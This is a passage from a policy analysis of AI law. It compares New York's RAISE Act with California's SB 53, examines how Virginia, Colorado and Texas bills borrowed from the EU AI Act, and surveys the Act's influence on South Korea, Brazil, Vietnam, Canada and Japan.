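| Provision | New York bill, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | New York law, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; some distilled models | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same as SB 53 |
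| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Release of models posing an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
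| When the deadline starts | Company learns of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred | Company discovers an incident | Company determines that an incident occurred or has reason to believe so |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
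| Protection for employees who report dangers | None specific to AI | Yes | None specific to AI |
| Exemptions | Academic research at accredited colleges and universities | None for universities | Academic research at New York colleges and universities; a public-private research consortium |
| Registration and fees for large developers | None | None | Statement renewed at least every two years; fees pay for the new office |

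The switch from spending to revenue could matter for young companies. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion, spends $300 million on computing to train one frontier model, and earns $50 million a year. The June bill would have applied to it in full. Under the final law, it would still have to publish basic information about its model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The section on fines also names only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if the start-up failed to report an incident.

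The smaller fines are unlikely to deter the companies they cover, because a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, compared with up to 2% under the June bill.

### Wording from California

The amended act's opening findings show how closely New York followed SB 53. All ten have counterparts among California's 16, in the same order. Two are identical, and another differs only in the name of the state. Both laws list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's benefits, a more obvious example in California than in New York.

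Two of the six findings that New York left out mention the California experts or their report, and one of these also mentions testimony at legislative hearings. New York's legislators could not easily have presented California's testimony as their own, but they could have cited the report. The act contains many of California's conclusions without referring to the evidence behind them.

The two laws also define "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" the same way. Copying helps companies here, because one that has worked out whether an event meets California's definition does not need a separate analysis for New York.

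New York's act also appears to contain a drafting error that arose from the copying. SB 53's transparency section requires developers to send summaries of risks from internal use of their models to the state, and a later section keeps those summaries out of public records by citing the transparency section. New York moved the requirement to its reporting section, but its confidentiality clause still cites the transparency section. A court would probably understand what legislators meant, but the mistake suggests that someone replaced California's section numbers with New York's without checking that the reference still worked.

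In other parts of the bill, the sponsors studied the wording closely. California requires a framework that describes how a company "approaches" risks, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" them. According to City & State, the sponsors won these changes in the negotiations. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, doubts that "handles" makes much practical difference, though it may suggest that companies must explain what they actually do. The words "in detail" restore something close to a requirement in the July version of SB 53.

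### Why Hochul chose California's text

Hochul gave two public reasons. First, she wrote in her approval memo that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and that the agreed changes would add "standardized criteria" for safety frameworks, as Berman and Oberfield report. She gave the second when she signed the bill, describing the law as "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

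The memo's complaint has some substance. The June bill required companies to implement "appropriate safeguards" without explaining what would be appropriate, while SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also found the original less prescriptive about how companies should govern and reduce risks. Replacing vague text with clearer text from another state would mean New York had learned something about drafting. The complaint could also explain why Hochul wanted to remove the ban, since "unreasonable risk" is open to interpretation. But it does not explain the change in fines, because a $10 million penalty is as specific as a $1 million one.

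Industry pressure more easily explains the lower fines. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the same week as the rewrite, Leading the Future, a political group funded by the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. Dayen adds that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

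The bill's supporters had influence too. A fundraiser that Bores held for Hochul brought in $250,000. On 12 December, a group of parents wrote to ask her to sign the bill as passed (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Some of them had lost children and blamed chatbots and social media. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the political group had "scared" Hochul, but called this a "gut reaction". Her spokesperson said that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions.

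Lapowsky's sources said that the industry group Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul ignored those preferences in her proposed rewrite. If she had wanted only to satisfy companies, she could have removed the provisions they disliked most and kept the rest. Adopting nearly all of SB 53 makes more sense if she also wanted the two laws to match.

But AI companies and start-ups had also suggested bringing the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, argued that if New York adopted a framework like California's, "we've just created a national standard". City & State notes that such a standard would also make stronger laws harder to pass. Newsom had encouraged other states to follow California too. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes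 him on the state's role in shaping policies "beyond our borders".

A shared standard is less useful here than in some other areas of law. As Lapowsky points out, residents of a state without a privacy law lack privacy rights, whereas SB 53 already made the leading developers publish their safety plans for anyone to read. A close copy in New York mainly lets another attorney general punish violations. That could still matter if California enforced its law weakly or a court struck it down. New York's act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and both MultiState and the Future of Privacy Forum think this could help it survive a legal challenge claiming that it regulates business outside the state.

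The most likely explanation is a wish for one standard, combined with pressure from companies that wanted it to be California's. This is closest to what diffusion research calls emulation, because SB 53 was attractive for having been enacted in California, not for having worked. Competition for business fits less well, since New York's law ended up slightly stricter than California's. Federal pressure may have made a shared position more appealing, but Hochul had sent her proposal before President Trump signed his executive order.

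The similarity between the two laws is also consistent with party influence, since Democrats governed both states. But party alone cannot explain why Hochul changed the bill, because a Democratic legislature had passed the stricter version.

### What New York could have learned

By December 2025, New York could have learned a lot from California's politics. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a ban and signed one without it, and Anthropic had supported the milder version. Samuels called California's framework "already more or less agreed to". A governor who wanted a law that companies would accept could copy a compromise that had already worked politically in California.

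None of this showed whether SB 53 made AI safer. New York's senate passed the amendments on 28 January 2026 and the assembly on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). SB 53 had been in effect for almost three months when Hochul signed them, so legislators could have read the first frameworks that companies had to publish. But they were carrying out the December agreement under which Hochul had signed the original bill, and reopening the terms would have broken it.

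New York did leave itself room to learn later. Its new office can make rules without another vote in the legislature, and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. From 2028, it must also produce an annual report recommending any changes to the law. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53's main definitions every year, but can only recommend changes. New York's duties begin a year after California's, which gives the new office time to see how companies respond to SB 53.

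The office probably cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, because the statute sets it. It could still ask for information about less serious events, including some that the June bill would have covered.

### Illinois and later bills

Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 copies California's definition of an incident and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

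The audit requirement was new in enacted state law, but audits had appeared in earlier bills. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have required them, and California's Assembly committee tried to add them to SB 53. The experts' report also included an argument for audits. In January 2026, MultiState expected safety advocates to try to add them to the existing laws.

Illinois's legislators also had more experience to draw on than New York's. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which OpenAI disputed. An independent auditor could examine such a claim using documents that outsiders cannot see. The early results therefore suggest a reason to add independent auditors, but legislators could have proposed this without those results, as others already had. Learning from results would be a much stronger explanation if a committee report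 cited the OpenAI dispute.

On 29 July 2026 a bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) proposed adding a similar requirement to the RAISE Act. Each year a large developer would have to hire an outside verifier to check whether it had followed its framework and whether its public statements matched the verifier's findings. The developer could not make payment depend on the result or choose a verifier in which it had a financial stake. From 2029 it could use only verifiers accredited by the state, and the public would see a summary of each report.

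This bill may have followed Illinois or revived the audits that New York's sponsors had given up a year earlier. Either way, it is more detailed than the RAISE Act needed to be when New York borrowed from SB 53, particularly on conflicts of interest. It would leave the definition of an incident unchanged, but legislators introduced it before California officials said publicly that OpenAI's breach fell outside SB 53, so this does not show that they had considered the problem and decided against fixing it.

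According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Michigan legislators had also introduced a frontier AI bill by the time New York finished its negotiations, and the bill is similar to the California and New York laws. The similarity alone does not show whether Michigan copied either state, since those two states had both drawn on SB 1047 and on companies' existing safety practices.

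## How much of the EU AI Act is in American state bills?

Virginia's HB 2094 contains a few passages that match the EU AI Act almost word for word, but the duties it would have placed on companies were mostly different and much lighter. People already disagreed about how closely such bills followed the Act before Governor Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 in March 2025. That February, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that state bills were importing major parts of the Act. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the similarities "hugely outweighed by differences".

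### Four exemptions

Both texts apply their main duties only to high-risk AI systems, so their reach depends heavily on which systems are exempt from that label. The table compares the exemptions in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the EU rule, with those in the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), the final version of HB 2094. It also shows which exemptions appear in Colorado's 2024 act.

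| EU AI Act: a system intended to... | Virginia's HB 2094 | Colorado's 2024 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "perform a narrow procedural task" | Same words | Kept |
| "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | Same words | Dropped |
| "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", if it does not replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review | "detect any decision-making patterns or any deviations from pre-existing decision-making patterns"; no condition about human review | Kept, with the condition |
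| "perform a preparatory task to an assessment relevant" to a listed use | "perform a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision" | Dropped |

An explanatory passage of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. Software that translates job applications before anyone assesses them would perform a preparatory task.

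The match is close but short. In Virginia's bill the four phrases take up 37 of roughly 6,000 words, or about 0.6%.

Virginia's version also lacks several of the EU's limits on these exemptions. In the EU, the exemptions apply only to systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and a company that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before selling the system. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal traits.

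Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants before a recruiter reads their applications. The EU AI Act treats this software as high-risk because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses and ranking people this way is profiling. Under Virginia's bill, the company could have argued that the ranking was only preparatory and therefore not high-risk.

Virginia's bill covered a tool that contributed to a decision only if its output was the "principal basis" for the decision, which roughly meant that no human gave the output meaningful consideration. Most tools in the four exempt groups would have fallen outside the bill even without the exemptions. The EU needs the exemptions because its list of high-risk uses covers whole fields, such as employment. Virginia's drafters had much less use for them, which suggests that they copied the passage without asking what it would add. They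 may also have kept it to reassure companies.

### How the wording reached Virginia

Virginia's drafters may never have worked from the AI Act itself. The bill that the Colorado General Assembly started with in 2024 had all four exemptions. An amendment from the senate's judiciary committee, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), left out preparatory tasks. The act that the Colorado General Assembly finally passed exempted only narrow procedural tasks and the detection of patterns. (CSIS mistakenly reports that Colorado kept the exemption for improving human work instead of the one for detecting patterns.)

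Colorado's first draft also had a long set of duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Like the AI Act, the draft would have required developers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Legislators removed all of these duties, which made the bill less like the AI Act.

Virginia's bill still contains the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, as Colorado's first draft did, but it places no separate duties on such models. One clause nevertheless refers to changes that affect a general-purpose model's "compliance", though it is unclear with what. The clause looks like a remnant of an earlier draft that contained such duties.

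A missing "or" also links Virginia's bill to text from the spring of 2024. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, relaxes its labelling rules for content in an artistic, satirical, "fictional or analogous work". Colorado's first draft and Virginia's bill both have "fictional analogous work". Colorado's draft predates the EU's published final text, so the error may have begun in a European draft. Either way, Virginia's drafters probably did not copy this passage from the final Act.

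Other parts of Virginia's bill clearly follow Colorado's finished act. Virginia's bill listed 19 technologies that would not count as high-risk, including spreadsheets and spell-checking. Colorado's act lists 18 of them, and Virginia added self-driving vehicles. The EU AI Act has no such list. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes the bill as "closely modeled" on Colorado's. The EU's wording therefore most likely reached Virginia through American drafts.

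### Wording older than the AI Act

Some similarities don't come from the AI Act. Both texts took their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that adopted it in 2019 and revised it in 2023. In all versions, an AI system "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, describe a consensus on this definition among state lawmakers and internationally. Two legislatures that use it may have had no contact with each other.

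The EU kept the OECD's references to autonomy and to systems that adapt after deployment, while Colorado and Virginia cut them. CSIS warns that the shorter definition could cover decades-old software that the EU leaves out. That worry is reasonable for Colorado's act, which applies to any "machine-based" system, but less so for Virginia's bill, which applies to "machine learning-based" systems and defines machine learning as building statistical models from data. Virginia's definition would exclude a program that follows rules written by hand, though it might include a simple statistical forecast.

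Virginia's bill covered decisions with a "material legal, or similarly significant, effect". Like Colorado's wording, this phrase derives from the GDPR. According to CSIS, negotiators tried several times to add this concept to the AI Act but failed.

Virginia's drafters could have taken the wording from the state's own privacy law, which Rice and colleagues note already used similar language. HB 2094 also defines a consumer as that law does, leaving out anyone acting in an "employment context". The exclusion makes sense in a privacy law that is not meant to cover employees' data, but in a bill about access to jobs it raises the question of whether job applicants had any protection.

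### Labels on AI-made content

CSIS concludes that Virginia's drafters "appear to have cribbed from the EU AI Act" in their labelling rules. Both texts require developers to make AI-generated content detectable, with allowances for artistic work and for AI that helps with standard editing. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* also describes the exception for standard editing.

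The rules would have worked very differently, however, and Virginia's would probably have covered little. The EU's duty to mark content applies to AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text, whether or not they are high-risk. Virginia's applied only to high-risk generative systems, meaning those intended to make or strongly influence consequential decisions. That would have excluded ordinary image generators. A hiring system that wrote its own rejection letters might have qualified as high-risk, but Virginia exempted text-only content.

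Virginia also changed the treatment of news. In the EU, someone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Colorado's first draft kept the review and responsibility requirements for this exemption. Virginia's bill dropped them and exempted anything published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A program that compares texts would find a strong resemblance between the EU and Virginia provisions, although the EU rule requires disclosure in cases where Virginia's did not.

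### What companies would have had to do

The AI Act is largely a product safety law. Each high-risk system sold in the EU must keep logs, use properly managed data, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Virginia's bill regulated the conduct of companies and set no technical requirements for their systems. CSIS slightly overstates this contrast, since a developer in Virginia would still have had to supply documents for each system. But the developer could have sold a rather inaccurate system if it disclosed the known limitations and took reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

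| | EU AI Act | Virginia's HB 2094 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms covered | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Algorithmic discrimination |
| Duties on developers, by CSIS's count | 19 (9 for the system, 10 for the company) | 2 |
| Duties on deployers, by CSIS's count | 4 | 3 |
| Impact assessments | Some deployers | Deployers in general |
| Right to appeal an adverse decision | No | Yes, with human review where practicable |
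| Enforcement | National authorities, which can take a system off the market | Attorney general, who may allow 45 days to correct a violation |
| Highest fine for breaking these duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $10,000 per wilful violation |
| Length | Almost 90,000 words | About 6,000 words |

The counts are crude because a single duty can involve one document or a dozen, but the EU does put most of the burden on the companies that make AI systems, while Virginia's bill put more of it on those that use them. CSIS argues that the bill's approach is unfair to small organisations and asks readers to imagine a public school trying to apply a highly technical fifty-page standard. That example doesn't work because the bill excluded government bodies, and a small private employer would have been a better one.

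Virginia's bill made compliance easier for companies that followed a recognised framework, and the EU AI Act has a similar provision called a presumption of conformity. But according to CSIS, the frameworks Virginia accepted would satisfy few, if any, of the AI Act's requirements.

The gap in fines is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Virginia's bill counted each violation separately, but did not specify whether each affected person was a separate violation. If each person did count, an employer that wilfully broke the rules for 1,500 applicants could have owed $15 million. For accidental violations, the limit was $1,000 each. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's limit of €15 million or 3% of turnover also applies to breaches of the labelling rules.

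Virginia's bill would have required more than the EU AI Act in a few respects. It would have required an impact assessment for any high-risk tool, whereas the AI Act does not require most private employers to write one before using a hiring tool. The bill would also have let people appeal adverse decisions. The AI Act gives them no such right, although the GDPR lets them contest fully automated decisions.

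### Wording or obligations

Ball and CSIS reached opposite conclusions partly because Ball gave more weight to wording and design, while CSIS gave more weight to obligations. For example, a state bill that copied every exemption in the AI Act but none of its duties would borrow much of the Act's text and require very little of companies.

Beyond shared phrases, Ball notes that the state bills and the AI Act regulate uses of AI in many of the same fields, such as employment, education and financial services. Both require developers to inform deployers about their systems, and deployers to plan for risks and assess them. He adds that legislators in many states introduced these bills within a short time, after meeting in the same working group. He thinks the resemblance to the AI Act is unlikely to be accidental, and he is plainly right about the four exemptions.

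The shared design is weaker evidence of copying because, as Ball himself explains, privacy laws in Europe and America had already made risk plans and impact assessments familiar to companies and legislators. His claim that the bills imported "major parts" of the AI Act is too strong for Virginia's bill, which had no product requirements, no separate duties for general-purpose models and no banned uses.

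Ball's estimate of the costs has the same problem. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, calculated that the AI Act could add up to 17% to a company's spending on AI, and Ball used this as a rough guide to the cost of the state bills. But similar wording is weak evidence of similar costs when the duties differ, and Virginia's differed a great deal from the Act's. Ball also wrote that people in Virginia could sue under the bill, but the final version ruled this out.

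CSIS is right about the obligations but too quick to treat the similarities as superficial. The exemptions help determine whether a company has any duties, and could have mattered more in a state with a broader definition of high-risk AI. CSIS usefully points out that the exemptions and the presumption of conformity, two of the clearest borrowings, both favour business. Critics who warned of European-style burdens were therefore often pointing to passages that would have reduced the burden.

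### Advice from EU officials

European influence also came through direct contact with lawmakers. In *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, Miller (2024) reported that Gerard de Graaf, the EU's digital envoy to Silicon Valley, was advising California lawmakers on three bills: Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's on automated decisions, Scott Wiener's SB 1047, and Buffy Wicks's on watermarking AI-generated images and videos. In February of that year, de Graaf had testified in Sacramento that his colleagues in Brussels were following the legislators' bills closely.

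De Graaf estimated that the three California bills together would cover about 80% of what the AI Act regulates. His job was to promote EU technology policy, and he seems to have counted the subjects the bills covered rather than the duties they imposed. By that measure, Virginia's labelling rule would also count as a match. None of the three bills became law.

EU officials also gave several presentations to the multistate group of legislators. Members said they wanted the EU's input because they hoped their rules would be compatible with those elsewhere. Miller reports that Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's act, described the group's reasoning as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it."

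These contacts make it much harder to argue that the resemblance is a coincidence, but they don't show that EU officials drafted any of the bills. De Graaf described the relationship with California as a "two-way street", and American legislators had good reasons of their own to consult people who had just written a long AI law.

### Texas's banned uses

The first Texas bill, HB 1709, contained duties for high-risk systems and also a list of banned uses, which Virginia and Colorado had not taken from the AI Act. Ball describes the list as borrowing heavily from the EU's. The AI Act bans social scoring (rewarding or punishing people for their general behaviour) and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. HB 1709 would have restricted both practices, along with some kinds of manipulation and some uses of biometric data.

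A Republican legislator in a state that prides itself on light regulation had thus proposed some of the AI Act's strictest rules. One of them, a ban on social scoring, costs American companies little because few make money from the practice, and conservatives who distrust government surveillance can support it. The narrower law that replaced HB 1709 still bans social scoring by government bodies.

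### Why lawmakers borrowed

The borrowed passages point mainly to emulation. Rodriguez treated the EU's decision to regulate as a reason in itself, whatever the results. Virginia's bill repeats a mistaken reference to compliance with duties it does not contain, along with exemptions it hardly needed, which suggests that drafters copied parts of the text without much scrutiny. The EU could not force any state to follow it, and there is little sign that states feared losing business to Europe.

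Legislators still made choices. Colorado's removed two exemptions and the duties for general-purpose models. Dropping the exemption for preparatory tasks closed an obvious loophole, which may reflect learning, but it may equally have been part of a bargain with consumer groups. Most of Virginia's changes instead made the rules easier on companies, which fits lobbying at least as well as learning.

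Neither Virginia's bill nor Colorado's cites any results from Europe. The omission alone proves little, since bills seldom explain where their ideas came from, but there were no results to cite. Capriglione filed HB 1709 in December 2024, before the EU's bans began to apply. Virginia's senate passed HB 2094 by 21 votes to 19 on 19 February 2025, 17 days after the bans began to apply. At the time of that vote, the EU's duties for high-risk systems had not begun, and its labelling rules were still more than a year away.

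Lawmakers could have studied the GDPR, which had been in force since 2018, and opponents of the bills did appeal to Europe's experience. CSIS quotes the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objecting that Virginia's bill followed the EU's "failed regulatory model" for digital technology. An opponent who had studied the GDPR's effects on small companies would have been learning from results, though from the results of a different law than the AI Act.

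Official evidence about the AI Act itself came later, in the 2026 amendment that postponed its high-risk rules. In it, the Council of the European Union acknowledged that delays in preparing for the rules had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". A state that now waited for finished standards before imposing similar duties would be learning from Europe's preparations. It could not yet learn whether the rules protect people from biased hiring tools, because no company has had to follow them.

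## Have other countries followed the EU AI Act, and why?

Several countries have adopted the AI Act's idea of sorting AI systems by risk, but few have adopted its strictest duties. South Korea and Vietnam have passed laws with risk categories. Brazil's bill has been pending in the lower house since December 2024, Canada's has lapsed, and Japan passed a law that relies on voluntary cooperation. Lawmakers and officials who explained their choices mostly talked about domestic industry and public trust, and they had no results from the Act's high-risk rules to cite.

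### How EU rules travel

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term Brussels Effect for the spread of EU rules abroad. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) calls the effect de jure when foreign legislatures use an EU law as a template, and de facto when companies follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. The GDPR spread in both ways. It inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide.

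Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- The EU market is too valuable for companies to give up.
- EU officials have the expertise and power to enforce the rules.
- The rules are strict, so a product that meets them usually satisfies other countries too.
- Companies cannot escape the rules by moving, because the rules follow the customer.
- Companies would find it hard or expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

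The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool in Europe and elsewhere. A laxer version would earn €60,000 a year more outside Europe than the EU version, but maintaining a second version would cost €100,000 a year. The company therefore saves €40,000 a year by selling the EU version everywhere. If maintaining the second version cost only €10,000 a year, the company would sell the laxer version outside Europe.

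*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments on both sides of whether companies will apply the EU's AI rules worldwide. The GDPR required companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, so they had little reason to keep a weaker set elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and changing a model for each market is expensive. Both arguments can be right, since the first fits a hiring tool whose EU duties are largely paperwork and the second fits the few companies that train the most advanced models.

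People also use "Brussels Effect" for things that aren't really alike. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four kinds of influence.

| Kind of influence | Example | Choice left to the foreign government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU law binds foreign companies directly | A Korean company sells a hiring tool in Germany | None |
| A foreign legislature adopts similar rules | Brazil's AI bill | Whether to copy, and how much |
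| Companies apply EU rules worldwide by choice | An American company uses one risk process for all its customers | None |
| Treaties and technical standards carry EU rules | The Council of Europe's AI convention | Whether to join or use them |

Only a government's own choice can count as policy diffusion. If many companies in a country follow the AI Act but its lawmakers have not adopted similar rules, that is not diffusion.

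Forecasts of the Act's influence abroad began well before it was final. Siegmann and Anderljung made the best-known one in 2022. Their summary, GovAI's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, "tentatively" concludes that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the EU's rules, which is more careful than Crum's description of them as particularly confident. Engler, writing for Brookings, expected less. He thought the Act would clearly affect AI in regulated products, such as machinery, and lead most websites to disclose their chatbots. He expected high-risk systems to change worldwide only if they ran on international platforms, and many local ones not to change much.

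### South Korea

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen, writing for the IAPP, describes it as following both the EU's act and Colorado's.

The Korean act's closest match to the EU's high-risk category is high-impact AI, which covers fields such as healthcare, education, finance, employment and essential public services, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a study of a diabetes prediction tool and the laws that applied to it, treats the two categories as equivalent. The Korean act also sets transparency duties for generative AI and safety requirements for frontier models, and it requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative.

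Korean legislators left out the EU's bans and, as Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA points out, its heavy checks before a product goes on sale. Developers of high-impact systems review the risks themselves and can choose to seek outside certification. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. Under the EU's law, a company with €1 billion in annual turnover can be fined up to 3% of that, or €30 million, for breaking the high-risk rules, about 1,400 times as much.

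The ministry in charge has said it wanted to promote AI adoption while building a foundation of safety and trust, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the ministry favours "minimum regulation". Bologa notes that the act comes with tax breaks and research funds meant to build up Korean AI companies. A government with those aims had good reason to adopt the EU's categories without most of the costs.

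South Korean legislators also submitted an AI bill before there was an EU one to copy. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* dates the first Korean bill to 2020, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Korean bill stalled partly because critics thought it put industry ahead of citizens. Public concern about deepfakes later strengthened the case for regulation. The Association cites a security company's research, which found that 53% of the people shown in deepfake pornography were Korean.

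Korea's final act merged 19 bills that legislators had introduced since May 2024, when EU governments gave the AI Act final approval. So the EU probably influenced the design of the Korean law more than the decision to pass one. If the high-impact category appears in a Korean bill from before April 2021, the EU may have influenced even the design less than it seems.

Some of the resemblance to the AI Act comes from privacy law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 2023 amendments to South Korea's privacy law let people object to fully automated decisions and ask for an explanation. These rights are much closer to the GDPR than to the AI Act. American state bills also took some of their "European" wording from privacy law.

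### Brazil

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that the bill sorts AI systems by their effect on people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets heavier duties for high-risk systems. This is the same basic design as the EU AI Act's.

Brazil's bill is stricter than the AI Act in places. *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, counts 68 duties in the bill and 43 in the Act. Fourteen of the Brazilian duties apply only to the public sector. Half of the 68 apply to developers, distributors and deployers alike, whereas the EU puts most of its duties on developers.

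The totals are only a rough comparison, because they count a duty to promote the Portuguese language the same as a duty to assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale. CSIS, using its own method, found only 23 duties on developers and deployers in the AI Act. But the bill does differ from the AI Act in content. Under the bill, people affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human supervision. Developers would have to reveal which copyrighted works they had used and pay the owners. The AI Act also has copyright duties, but it doesn't make developers pay.

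Brazil's AI bill grew out of a commission of jurists. A Senate committee then examined it alongside other AI bills, according to the report of its rapporteur, Gomes. Lawyers who already worked with a GDPR-inspired privacy law would naturally look to Europe again, whether to emulate it or to learn from its drafting. The bill's individual rights are consistent with either explanation. Its copyright payments look like a response to Brazilian publishers and artists, since the EU Act had no such rule to copy.

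The bill has since stalled. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes a timetable that would have brought a vote on 27 May 2026. The law firm blames the missed vote on political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the 2026 elections. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reports that Hugo Motta, the president of the lower house, said in June that progress depended on talks with the Senate first. Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the lower house in early November.

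Since March 2026, Brazil's data protection authority has run a small experiment in which it supervises three companies as they test AI systems for medicine, railway management and the security of AI agents. The first report mostly covers how to organise such tests, and it recommends better communication between the companies and a university centre. Later stages will cover security, transparency and data governance, so Brazil's legislators could soon have some local evidence.

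### Canada, Vietnam and Japan

Canada's government introduced an early AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022. It would have put duties on "high-impact" systems, and Bologa says it mirrored Europe's approach. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session before a final vote. Every other unfinished government bill lapsed too, so its failure does not show that Canadian legislators had studied the European model and rejected it.

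Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk ones. On that point it is closer to the AI Act than South Korea's law is. The resemblance alone does not show whether Vietnamese drafters admired the EU's law, wanted to reassure foreign investors, or found its structure convenient. They could also have studied South Korea's act, which had not yet taken effect when Vietnam's law passed.

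In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed an AI law that promotes research and use and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Unlike the EU AI Act, it contains no fines and no high-risk category. Japan had watched the European debate, so its choice may reflect a political lesson about the burden of EU rules. But the law also continues Japan's preference for voluntary frameworks, which Bologa describes, and that preference could explain the law without any European influence.

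### Why few countries copied the whole Act

Bologa found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the EU AI Act. Her list is now out of date because Canada's bill has lapsed and Vietnam has passed a law. She also mentions Peru, which has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, though analysts say it lacks the means to enforce them. Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, but this is weak evidence of the Act's appeal because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and generally has to adopt the EU's single-market rules.

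Her explanations are that the Act is complicated, came before international talks had produced much agreement, and makes companies pay for compliance before they sell anything. Korean legislators left out pre-sale checks, among other things, which supports the point about costs. Brazil's longer list of duties suggests that complexity doesn't deter everyone.

Countries also have less to gain from copying the AI Act than they had from copying the GDPR. Crum notes that many countries followed the GDPR to keep personal data flowing to and from the EU. Copying the AI Act brings little comparable benefit, because a Korean company that sells hiring software in Germany has to meet the EU's requirements whatever Korean law contains. Lee and Nam (2026), of ZDNet Korea, reported that when EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, people in the Korean industry expected little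 extra effect at home but more for companies selling abroad.

Concern about the EU market does not always lead a government to copy the AI Act. Bologa reports that Swiss authorities want to stay compatible with EU rules to avoid putting Swiss companies at a disadvantage. But they rejected an equivalent of the AI Act and plan to adjust existing laws to fit the Council of Europe's convention.

California's legislators received direct advice from Brussels. The reasons given in South Korea and Brazil do not include such advice, but it may still have played a part there, since officials meet at summits and rarely publish their conversations.

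### Similar words, weaker duties

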